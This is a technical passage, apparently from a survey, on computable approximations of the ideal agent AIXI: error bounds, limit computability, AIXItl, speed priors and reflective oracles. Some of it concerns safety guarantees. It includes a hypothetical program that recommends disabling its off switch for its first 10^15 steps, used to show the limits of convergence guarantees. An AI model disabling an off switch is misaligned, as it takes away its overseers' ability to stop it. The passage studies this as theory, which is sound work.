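For an agent that knows its computable environment, by contrast, ε-optimal policies are computable for every ε above zero, because a program can look far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, choosing an action within η of the best in every cycle can reduce the total value by up to η/(1 − 0.9) = 10η, so η has to be below 0.001. Looking 66 cycles ahead is enough, because less than 0.001 of the discount weight lies beyond that. The same program can take ε as an input and look further ahead when ε is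 smaller. With two actions and two percepts, though, the tree of possible futures over 66 cycles has 4⁶⁶, or about 5 × 10³⁹, branches.

### Closeness in action probabilities

A bound on action probabilities would give much more than a bound on value. Suppose that the program's error is at most d after every history. Let the program and the ideal act in two copies of the same environment, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. As long as their histories agree, they take the same action with probability at least 1 − d, and the environment can then send both the same percept. They are still in step after T cycles with probability at least (1 − d)^T. While they are in step, an event happens to both or to neither. The probability of any event within T cycles therefore differs between them by at most

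1 − (1 − d)^T

which is never more than T · d. With d at one in a million and T at 100,000, this is about 0.095. If the ideal never disables its off switch, the program does so within 100,000 cycles with probability at most 0.095. The bound holds in every environment, and nobody has to decide in advance which events matter. But it grows with time. After a million cycles it is 0.63, and keeping it below 0.01 for 100,000 cycles requires a d of about one in ten million.

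*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017), a paper in verification, proves this kind of bound for a general class of systems called labelled Markov chains, which move at random between states and show a label in each. For an agent, the states would be histories. Two states are ε-bisimilar if they show the same label and, for any set of states that one may enter next, the other enters states ε-bisimilar to those with at least the same probability minus ε. If two systems start in ε-bisimilar states, the probability of any event within k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. No smaller bound holds in general, because the difference is exactly this large when one system never fails and the other fails with probability ε at each step. Bian and Abate also prove that an observer who sees one run from a system chosen by a fair coin can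 guess correctly which system produced it with probability at most 1/2 plus half the bound. In the example with 100,000 cycles, that is about 0.55.

Some earlier work compared only the probabilities of entering sets of states that already include every match of their members. Bian and Abate showed that this definition is too weak. For example, a row of 101 states could have chances of moving to a failure state that rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each state matches its neighbour to within 0.01, so any set that includes one of these states and every match of its members includes the whole row. Two systems that move to opposite ends of the row in their first step therefore count as matching, even though one is certain to fail in the second step and the other cannot fail in that step.

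The method gives useful numbers with the stronger definition. Bian and Abate took a weather model in which humidity varies continuously and replaced it with one that has 1,000 humidity bands. The simpler model gave a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days in the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability was 0.365845.

A tolerance also makes refinement proofs harder to chain. Exact refinement is transitive, but if one system is within 0.01 of a second, and the second is within 0.01 of the specification, the first is only guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the specification. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions of approximate bisimulation. Under some, tolerances add up in this way. Others require the relation to be transitive, so that engineers can merge equivalent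 states into a smaller model. Under those definitions, tolerances no longer add up this way, and the relation can even fail to hold between two systems that are exactly bisimilar.

Programming-language researchers have built similar bounds into logics for proofs about code. *Approximate Relational Reasoning for Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Haselwarter, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Approxis, a logic for comparing an implementation with an idealised program. Approxis uses error credits, which Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Error Credits*. With a credit of ε, we can ignore outcomes with a total probability of at most ε. If one program draws a number from 0 to 98 and another from 0 to 99, we can use a credit of 1/100 to ignore the draw of 99, then treat the two draws as equal.

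The main example Haselwarter and colleagues give is a lemma from cryptography that limits how well anyone can tell a random function from a random permutation. A random function, unlike a random permutation, may give two inputs the same output. After i queries, the chance that the function's next output repeats an earlier one is at most i/N, where N is the number of possible outputs. Adding these chances over Q queries gives the lemma's limit, Q(Q − 1)/2N. With 2⁶⁴ possible outputs and a million queries, this is about 3 in 100 million. Several published proofs of the lemma contained mistakes, and Haselwarter and colleagues checked theirs by machine.

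Error credits can also prove that two programs are exactly equivalent, by showing that the distance between them is below every positive ε. For example, one can simulate a die by flipping three coins, reading the result as a number from 0 to 7, and starting again if it is 6 or 7. The chance of having no result after ten rounds is less than one in a million and keeps shrinking toward zero, so the procedure gives exactly the distribution of a fair die. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the same technique for concurrent programs. No similar proof is possible for AIXI, because each deterministic program's error has a lower limit above zero. These logics also require the specification to be a program, which AIXI, being uncomputable, is not.

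No program's action probabilities are usefully close to AIXI's after every history. This argument is also new here. Suppose there are two actions, AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, and a program's error d is always below 1/2. The program then always gives AIXI's action a probability above 1/2. A second program could compute these probabilities and take the more likely action, which would make it an exact, computable AIXI, and that cannot exist. A program that flips a fair coin has an error of exactly 1/2 after every history, and no program can guarantee a smaller one.

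Predictions have the same limit. Always giving the next bit a probability of 1/2 is never off from the Solomonoff prior's prediction by more than 1/2, and no program can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a program's predictions were always within some fixed δ < 1/2 of the prior's. Putnam's recipe gives a computable sequence in which the program never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. The prior's probability for the first t bits would then be at most (1/2 + δ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. This contradicts dominance, which implies that the prior's probability for the first t bits of any computable sequence stays above some positive constant.

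Both limits concern guarantees after every history, and weaker guarantees may be possible. One option is to let the program err by more than d on some histories. If those histories have a total probability of η when the ideal acts, we can add η to the bound on events. Since η depends on the environment, the new bound covers only the environments for which somebody has worked it out. Another option is to bound the total error, as Solomonoff's theorem does for his predictor when the truth is computable. In Leike and Hutter's version, the expected sum of the squared errors over all time is at most 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the truth. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the prediction is off by 0.1 or more in at most about 35,000 steps on average. For safety this is weaker than a limit on each step, since those steps could include the ones that determine whether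 an accident happens.

### Whether closer is always better

All these measures rest on the assumption that getting closer to the ideal is an improvement. Philosophers have examined the same assumption for human reasoning. Bayesian epistemology requires degrees of belief that no person can maintain, and one defence of its standards is that people can approximate them. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) develops this defence, arguing that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better. But in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, Staffel (2017) shows that agents who fall short of the ideal do not always get the best results by following the ideal's rules.

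AIXI's definition values each action on the assumption that every later action will also be optimal, so a program that copies only some of AIXI's actions can do worse than one that copies none. Suppose that a ledge 20 steps long leads to a reward of 0.9, a safe detour leads to a reward of 0.8, and a fall earns nothing. An agent that never slips should take the ledge. A program that slips with probability 0.01 at each step gets across with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so its expected reward on the ledge is only about 0.74. If it copies AIXI's choice to take the ledge but not AIXI's later steps, it does worse than a program that never copies AIXI and takes the detour.

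Daoust adds in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that some agents have no ideal to compare themselves with. A fair comparison requires an ideal agent with the same knowledge. But a person may know that they have reasoned badly and defer to experts to compensate, whereas an ideally rational agent cannot know this about itself, because it would be false. The objection has less force for AIXI, because its definition specifies actions after every history, including histories full of mistakes, so there is always an action to compare. The ledge example shows that part of the objection remains, since AIXI's action is the right one for an agent that will make no more mistakes, and the program has, or should have, information that it will make more.

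The theory of the second best, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, is a general result in economics about such cases. If one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions may make things worse. A standard illustration is a monopoly that pollutes. Breaking it up removes one departure from the ideal market, but output and pollution both rise, and if nobody can tax the pollution, the result may be worse overall. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, argues that such problems also arise in Bayesian settings, and that talk of "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous.

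The same thing can happen inside an agent. It happens in the earlier choice between machines A and B if B also gives no reward for its first ten cycles. A program that ignores breakdowns, as before, and looks only five cycles ahead predicts no reward from B, so it chooses A, as the ideal would. If an engineer then makes the program look as far ahead as the ideal does, it chooses B. Because it still ignores breakdowns, it values B at 0.99, when B is really worth 0.49 and A is worth 0.60. Its planning is now closer to the ideal's, but its choice is worse, because the two faults had been cancelling each other out.

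People disagree about how far this counts against aiming at an ideal. In political philosophy, *Assessing ideal theories* considers whether reformers should aim for arrangements with the features of a perfectly just society. It concludes that the theory of the second best is not a compelling objection to this in general, but that it obliges defenders of ideals to analyse causes and compare the available alternatives. The same seems true of agents. If a program's action probabilities are within a very small d of the ideal's after every history, the bound on events holds and no hidden interaction can break it. Improving one component gives no such guarantee, so engineers have to check what the whole program does after the change.

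## Approximation in the limit

Allowing a small error in value does not make AIXI computable on every universal machine. A weaker replacement for refinement lets the program keep revising its answer and asks only that it eventually be right. Suppose a program φ takes a history h and a number of steps k, and returns a provisional action φ(h, k). It approximates a policy π in the limit if every history h has a settling time s(h) such that

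φ(h, k) = π(h) for every k ≥ s(h)

The program does not output s(h).

The idea goes back to two papers published side by side in 1965, in which E. Mark Gold called it limiting recursion and Hilary Putnam wrote of trial and error predicates. In both versions, a machine answers a yes-or-no question and may change its answer finitely many times, and only the last answer counts. Gold and Putnam both proved that such machines answer exactly the questions that an ordinary program could answer with a halting oracle.

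### A version of AIXI that converges

Leike and Hutter require any ideal for a perfect agent to be limit computable. Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite horizon fails this test on some universal machines, even for epsilon-optimal policies. Leike and Hutter's recursive value function, which counts every reward the agent receives, passes it. The value of a policy π after a history h that ends just before cycle t is

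W(π, ξ, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σ over m ≥ t, Σ over eₜ…eₘ of γₘrₘ · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, the actions of π)

The best such value can be approximated by writing it as a fraction. The denominator is the mixture's probability for the percepts in h, multiplied by the remaining discount weight. The numerator is the best attainable sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by the probability of all the percepts up to it, including those in h. At stage k, a program looks k cycles ahead and runs every environment program it has listed so far for k steps. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead or discovering more programs can't lower the numerator. The denominator never falls either. Both therefore converge, and so does their ratio, though it may rise and fall along the way.

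This fails for the original definition because looking further ahead can also lower the estimate. A history that ends in cycle 50 contributes its rewards when the program looks 40 cycles ahead, but nothing when it looks 60 ahead. The estimate may therefore be too low because the program has missed some environments, or too high because it has counted histories that will end.

Even if a program's value estimates converge, its choice of action may not. When two actions tie, their estimates can keep overtaking each other forever, so a program that always picks the higher estimate never settles. Leike and Hutter avoid this by rounding values to a grid. A simpler rule is to keep the current action until another's estimate is ahead by more than a margin δ. Once the estimates are close to their limits, every switch raises the true value by at least δ/2, so only finitely many switches can follow.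 The final action's value is within δ of the best, so a small enough δ gives an epsilon-optimal policy.

The tolerance can also shrink at any computable rate over the agent's lifetime, so that the agent's value approaches the optimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that they have found a limit-computable perfect agent.

### A recommendation that changes when a program halts

Suppose an agent can wait or open a valve. The approximating program has found several environment programs that reproduce the history so far. Their total weight is 2 units, and on average across them, waiting is worth 0.60 and opening the valve is worth 0.50.

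Another environment program, q, has a weight of 1 unit. It first runs some program p and prints the percepts in the history only if p halts. In q, waiting is worth 0.20 and opening the valve is worth 0.90. If p halts, q joins the mixture, which makes waiting worth (2 · 0.60 + 1 · 0.20)/3, or about 0.47, and opening the valve worth (2 · 0.50 + 1 · 0.90)/3, or about 0.63. A third environment program, r, has a weight of 3 units and depends in the same way on a program p′. In r, waiting is worth 0.80 and opening the valve is worth 0.30.

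| Environment programs found | Total weight | Waiting | Opening the valve | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first group | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Wait |
| The first group and q | 3 | 0.47 | 0.63 | Open the valve |
| The first group, q and r | 6 | 0.63 | 0.47 | Wait |

If p halts after a trillion steps, the program recommends waiting until then, and afterwards it recommends opening the valve. If neither p nor p′ ever halts, waiting was right from the start. The two runs are identical until p halts, so an engineer could not tell from any log of the computation which one is happening.

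The changes eventually stop. Once the program has found environments with 99 per cent of the weight that fits the history, the remaining environments can move each value by at most 0.01, so they cannot reverse a lead of more than 0.02. But the program cannot determine when it has reached 99 per cent, because any environment program still running might yet print percepts that match the history.

### The missing settling time

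If we could compute an upper bound on s(h) for every history h, we could run φ for that many steps and return its answer, so the limit policy would be computable. But exact AIXI is not computable on any universal machine, and every universal machine has a tolerance that no deterministic program can meet. A policy that meets such a tolerance in the limit therefore has no computable bound on its settling times.

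The same argument rules out a reliable signal that φ's answer is final. If such a signal always came eventually and was always correct, we could compute the final answer by waiting for it. A correct signal that comes only in some cases is possible, as in the halting problem, where an answer of 1 is final.

Settling times can be enormous even for tiny programs. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that halt when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. At least one such machine with six states halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

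Convergence also doesn't constrain what a program does at any particular stage. We could change φ so that for its first 10¹⁵ steps it recommends disabling the off switch, then continues as before, and its limit would be the same. Exact refinement would rule out the changed program at its first forbidden action, but no finite run can violate a requirement to be right eventually.

### Every history, but not all at once

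The definition requires only pointwise convergence, so the settling time can differ from one history to the next. Uniform convergence would require a single k large enough for every history, and for AIXI no such k exists. If one did, "run φ for k steps" would be an ordinary program for the limit policy, even if nobody knew the value of k.

After any fixed number of steps, φ still gives the wrong answer at infinitely many histories. If it were wrong at only finitely many, we could list the corrections in a table, and φ with this table would be a program for the limit policy, which is uncomputable.

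An agent has to act at some point, whether its computation time per cycle is fixed, as in AIXItl, or grows with its history. Suppose it runs φ for a million steps in the first cycle, two million in the second, and so on. This policy is still computable, so by the proof for AIXI there is a history at which its action is not optimal. The same is true of any other computable schedule.

For a finite set of histories, a large enough k does exist, namely the largest of their settling times. With two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of 100 cycles, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁹ histories at which the agent has to act. No general method finds a k large enough for all of them, and checking a million histories gives no bound for the others.

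Suppose someone has proved that the limit policy never opens the valve. At each history, φ then eventually stops outputting that action. But after any given number of steps, φ might still output it at infinitely many histories. Properties that are closed under limits carry over from the provisional policies to the limit policy, but an engineer needs a theorem about the limit policy to carry over to the provisional ones.

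### What a lower bound can justify

If a quantity is lower semicomputable, every provisional answer is a proven lower bound. Suppose a guard program must refuse any action with more than a 1 per cent probability of causing some specified harm within ten cycles, and this probability is lower semicomputable. For one action, the guard's running total goes from 0.002 to 0.006 and then to 0.011. The guard can then refuse the action, because the total will never fall. For another action, the total is 0.0001 after a week. The true probability could be 0.0001 or 0.3, depending on what the unfinished programs do. A lower bound on the probability of harm can therefore justify refusing an action, but it can't justify approving one.

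To approve an action, the guard needs an upper bound on the probability of harm. It could get one by adding up the probability of ten harmless cycles and subtracting the total from 1. If the total reaches 0.995, the probability of harm is at most 0.005 and the guard can approve the action. But programs that stop producing output add to neither the harmful total nor the harmless one. If they account for 0.03 of the probability, the upper bound never falls below 0.03, and the guard never approves the action, even if it is harmless. If no probability is missing, the lower and upper bounds converge to the same value and the probability of harm is computable.

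The guard also needs a default for actions it hasn't yet decided on. Blocking them may rule out some harmless actions forever, while allowing them is safe only if the guard refuses harmful ones in time.

For an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior, even a refusal may not be final. The agent needs the probability of harm given its history h, which is the probability of h followed by harm, divided by the probability of h. The program's estimates of both probabilities rise as it runs. Suppose the estimates are 0.001 and 0.05, a ratio of 2 per cent, so the guard refuses. If the program then finds more harmless environments that fit the history, its estimate of the probability of h might rise to 0.2, which would lower the ratio to 0.5 per cent. Leike and Hutter showed that the Solomonoff prior's conditional probabilities are neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

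The guard can still get a valid lower bound by replacing the denominator with 1, since no probability exceeds 1. But this bound is useless after a long history. If the history has probability 2^(−200), the bound cannot exceed 2^(−200), even if harm is certain.

### Approximations that never agree

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff induction conflict. Critics object that the method's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that the predictions of any two universal machines almost surely converge as data accumulates. Critics also object that no program can compute the predictions, and defenders reply that programs can approximate them. Neth points out that these computable approximations need not converge to one another.

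As Putnam argued, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the theorem that guarantees convergence doesn't apply. Neth draws on Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's result that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

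Two simple priors show how this happens. The first treats every bit as a fair coin flip. The second gives probability 1/2 to an endless run of zeros and 1/2 to fair coin flips. After ten zeros, the second prior's probability that every later bit will be 0 is about 0.999. The first prior's probability is 0 and stays there however many zeros follow.

We could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences. They would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender might instead treat the approximations only as tools for calculating the agent's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such probabilities, since a physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

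The dilemma applies more to programs in use than to approximation in the limit. Neth treats an approximation as one fixed computable prior. If two programs approximate the same Solomonoff prior in the limit, their answers at any fixed history converge to each other as computing time grows. But once each program has a fixed schedule for how long to compute, more data does not guarantee that they will agree. Two laboratories could therefore start from the same definition of AIXI and the same universal machine, and build agents whose predictions never agree.

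A further objection is that limit computability is only one of several levels at which one could look for an ideal. A stricter level might require a program that meets a stated error bound or runs in polynomial time. A looser one might allow agents with halting oracles, or an endless series of better agents with no best one. A design that works at one level may be impossible at another. If a limit-computable agent exists, that is therefore weak evidence that a fast program can behave similarly, but if none exists, that is a strong reason to look for a different ideal.

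### Agents that model one another

AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable environments. An environment that contains another AIXI is generally not among them, so two AIXI agents may not learn to predict each other. Giving both agents a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because their optimal policies then become harder to compute as well.

A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask it whether a given machine, which may use the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random. For example, a machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would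 never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

If a machine might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the machine's possible outputs. This turns every semimeasure into a proper probability distribution. A program can estimate each probability by binary search, and 20 questions to the oracle are enough to get within one millionth.

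The first proof that reflective oracles exist used a fixed-point theorem and gave no way to construct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that at least one is limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the construction to more than two possible outputs. At stage k, the program assigns provisional answers to the first k questions on a list, as probabilities in multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with the machines' behavior. If they are, it moves on to the next question with a finer grid of probabilities. If no extension is consistent, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program backtracks to each stage only finitely often and its answers converge,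 although it cannot determine which of its current answers will later change.

Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Players who know the rules of a repeated game and hold such beliefs eventually play almost a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When the game is unknown, the players use Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then draws again. These strategies are limit computable, and in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1.

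*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so it can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an identical copy, where an agent following the classical theory would defect. Even if an ideal agent can model other agents consistently, someone still has to decide how it should reason about them.

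Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that the best predictor with a reflective oracle belongs to its own class of hypotheses, which lets it learn rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff prior can fail to learn this rule. With the oracle, we can define a hypothesis that applies the rule to even bits and copies the predictor's own probabilities for odd bits. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so dominance limits how much it can outperform the predictor. If describing the hypothesis takes 100 bits, including the fixed overhead, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. The bound holds for every sequence that follows the rule, but it does not determine when those errors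 will occur.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) points out that reflective oracles change the model of computation, and that ordinary randomisation does not make exact universal prediction possible. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they think it more plausible for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. If two agents approximate an oracle but stop the search at different stages, they may hold conflicting provisional answers about each other, and the theorems about their behaviour in the limit do not bound the resulting errors.

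## Approximation within a budget of time and program length

An agent has to stop computing before it can act, so a designer can build the stopping point into the agent's definition. A resource-indexed approximation is a family of programs, one for each budget of time, memory or program length, meant to approach the ideal as the budget grows. Each member is an ordinary program that engineers could in principle run.

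Running φ for B steps, where φ approximates AIXI in the limit, gives one such family, with one member for each budget B. The family's convergence doesn't constrain how any single member behaves, so we also need to know what the member at a given budget is optimal for and how fast the family approaches the ideal. AIXI earns the highest expected reward under the universal prior, although *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that another agent may do better in a particular environment. A program with a limited budget has to be optimal for something narrower than expected reward under that prior.

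### How AIXItl chooses an action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) rejects the obvious way to limit AIXI's computation, which is to keep only environment programs in its mixture that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. The resulting agent outperforms only agents that plan by brute force, and a chess program that plans by brute force in a reasonable time plays badly.

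In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter had already described another design, AIXItl, which limits the policies instead of the environments. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a number, called its claim, which estimates the reward its policy will earn. A program is valid if its claim never exceeds its policy's true value in the universal mixture, whatever the history. The highest attainable value is uncomputable but lower semicomputable, so a program can approach it from below and use the result so far as its claim. To keep this property, Hutter doesn't divide values by the probability of the history, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect their ranking.

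AIXItl has three budgets: t steps per program per cycle, l bits per program, and l_P bits per proof. It works as follows.

1. Write out every string of l_P bits, and find the ones that encode a proof, in some fixed formal system, that a particular program is valid. Keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
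4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

Suppose one program claims 0.40 and would wait, and another claims 0.55 and would pull a lever. A third would earn 0.90 by opening a valve but claims only 0.10, the highest lower bound it can establish. A fourth always claims 1, but it isn't valid, so step 1 has removed it, provided that the formal system proves only true statements. AIXItl pulls the lever because 0.55 is the highest remaining claim.

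A cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, so a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 million years to choose one action. A 100-bit program is shorter than 13 characters of ordinary text. Checking the proofs before the first action takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l, since a proof about a program must include the program.

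Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes an algorithm that avoids the factor 2^l but has an even longer set-up. Given a program p*, the algorithm searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function within stated times, and runs the one with the best time bound. It always gives the same output as p*, so this is exact refinement with an automatic search for the proof. The method can't be applied to AIXI itself, because it has to start from a program and no program computes AIXI.

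### What Hutter proved about AIXItl

By Hutter's theorem, AIXItl's winning claim after every history is at least as high as the claim of any program that fits within l and t and has a proof of validity that fits within l_P. This follows almost immediately from the construction, because every such program is one of the candidates.

The theorem covers only programs that can justify their actions with provable claims of high value, so it doesn't show that AIXItl is the best agent within its budget. A trained neural network might act very well and still never be selected, because nobody has a short proof about its value in the universal mixture. AIXItl is also far too slow to be one of its own candidates, since it takes about 2^l times as long as they do. Finding the best program that a given machine can run is a separate problem, known as bounded optimality.

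The theorem also compares claims, not rewards. Suppose program A claims 0.5 for a long route and AIXItl starts following it. In the next cycle the history is longer, A runs out of time, and step 3 sets its claim to 0. AIXItl then switches to program B, which claims 0.1, and may earn less than if it had followed A throughout. Hutter raises the related concern that programs have to continue strategies that other programs began, like a chess player taking over someone else's game. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the winning claim would be a true lower bound on AIXItl's own value if no program's claim ever exceeded the expected sum of its next reward and its next claim, but validity doesn't require this.

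As for AIXI itself, Hutter writes only that AIXItl's behaviour should converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three budgets grow. A more definite statement follows from Hutter's own construction. For any history h, there are provably valid programs whose claims come as close as we like to V*(ξ, h), the highest value that any policy can reach. Once the budgets admit a program whose claim is within ε of this value, the winning claim w and AIXItl's action a satisfy

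V*(ξ, h) − ε ≤ w ≤ V*(ξ, h, a)

so the action is within ε of the best, on the scale that the claims use. If one action is strictly best after h, AIXItl takes it at every large enough budget. The family therefore approaches AIXI one history at a time. No program can compute how large a budget each history needs, for the same reason that settling times have no computable bound. And if we adapt AIXItl to discounted rewards and an unlimited lifetime, its largest shortfall over all histories never goes to zero, because every universal machine has a tolerance that no deterministic program can meet.

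A proof that AIXI never opens a certain valve may not carry over to AIXItl at a budget feasible today, because the claims might all be close to 0, which would make AIXItl's choice almost arbitrary. But the inequality w ≤ V*(ξ, h, a) holds at every budget. If the winning claim were 0.4 and we had a proof that opening the valve after h is worth at most 0.3, we could conclude that AIXItl won't open it. That upper bound is hard to find because AIXItl's proofs supply only lower bounds.

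### Speed priors

AIXItl keeps the universal mixture and restricts the policies. A speed prior changes the mixture, giving less weight to programs that run slowly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse two of them. The simpler one to write down divides each program's weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

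where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. A 20-bit program that needs 100 steps then has about ten times the weight of a 10-bit program that needs a million. Under the Solomonoff prior, the 10-bit program would have 1,024 times the weight of the other. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, has 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)), up to a constant factor.

Penalising slow programs supplies the error bound that the Solomonoff prior lacks. An algorithm can compute Schmidhuber's prior in phases, and after k phases the programs it hasn't yet counted can add at most 2^(−k) to the estimate. Twenty phases take about 40 million steps and leave at most one millionth uncounted. A guard program could use this bound to approve harmless actions as well as to refuse harmful ones. But the running time grows quickly with the length of the history. A history of 100 bits may have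 a probability of only 2^(−200), so the algorithm needs at least 200 phases, or about 6 × 10⁶² steps, to estimate it usefully. In general, Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time to compute, and S takes doubly exponential time.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, and the proof is a version of Putnam's argument. Filan and colleagues show that a predictor based on S makes only on the order of log n errors in the first n symbols of any sequence computable in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program could approximate S closely, Putnam's construction would turn it into a polynomial-time sequence on which the predictor gets every symbol wrong, contradicting that bound.

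Prediction takes less time when the data are easy to generate. If a sequence can be generated in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's prior can be computed along it in polynomial time, while the known method for S still takes exponential time. But S provably learns random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, and as of 2016 it was not known whether Schmidhuber's prior does too. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk had described a predictor that runs in polynomial time but learns only sources within a time limit fixed in advance. Raising the limit gives a resource-indexed family of predictors, each of which can learn some sources that the previous one cannot.

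More computing brings an estimate closer to the speed prior, not to the Solomonoff prior, so a theorem about AIXI does not directly apply to an agent that uses a speed prior. Filan and colleagues' results cover only prediction. S gives a total probability of at most 1/t to everything that no program can print within t steps. That includes all outputs of more than t symbols, since printing a symbol takes at least one step. This could matter a great deal for an agent, because if we interpret missing probability as death, an agent using S would be almost certain that it will die before receiving its millionth symbol. A designer would have to choose another interpretation and then prove any safety theorem again under it.

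### An exactly computable variant

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, avoids the halting problem by writing the hypotheses in a language where every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus. A computer can then calculate the value of each action to any precision, because it can calculate the total prior weight of the programs it hasn't run. To avoid ties, Katayama lowers each program's weight by a random fraction of at most 2^(−64), so that the agent can pick the exact best action with probability 1. Katayama calls this agent Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI).

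The specification that UCAI exactly refines is the optimal policy for a mixture of terminating programs, not AIXI. This mixture is narrow enough that the proof of AIXI's uncomputability does not apply. The mixture excludes any environment that runs UCAI, because UCAI can run every program in its language, and no language of this kind can express a program that does that.

The proof of a theorem about AIXI also works for UCAI, in any environment that the language can describe, if it needs only an optimal policy for a mixture that contains the true environment. It fails for UCAI if the mixture must contain every computable environment. Katayama argues that terminating programs are enough, because we can reasonably expect an environment to finish each step, and such an environment can still simulate a Turing machine over many steps.

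The comparison with AIXItl in Katayama's title needs correcting because the paper describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs, whereas Hutter's algorithm limits those of policies. UCAI does allow more environments than the truncated mixture that Hutter rejected, but this doesn't show that it acts better than AIXItl.

UCAI also has no bound on its running time. The number of possible futures still grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and the agent has to weigh many environment programs for each one. Katayama suggests that an agent facing a deadline choose at random among the actions whose values can't yet be told apart from the digits computed so far. A program that does this no longer refines the specification, and a proof about UCAI doesn't cover its random choices.

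### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented the first practical approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They regarded AIXI as a standard of optimality that can guide algorithm design, and they replaced both its learning and its planning with methods that require less computation.

Their agent learns with context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression. Its hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from at most the last D bits. One tree might use only the last bit if that was a 1, and the last two bits otherwise. Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, but CTW computes their exact mixture by updating only six nodes for each new bit.

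The agent plans by simulating possible futures with this model. Each simulation starts with actions that have done well or been tried only a few times so far, then continues with random actions up to a fixed horizon. The agent averages the simulated rewards and takes the action with the highest average.

As the number of simulations grows, these averages converge to the best values attainable in the model up to the horizon, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero. Veness and colleagues also prove that the model's values become accurate if trees of depth D or less can describe the true environment. Suppose each percept is one reward bit, the true tree has eight leaves, all at depth 3, and the agent looks four cycles ahead, so the total reward is between 0 and 4. Their bound on the average squared error is below 1 after 10,000 cycles and about 0.01 after a million. The bound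 applies to a fixed policy and averages over the histories that policy produces, so the error on a rare history can still be large.

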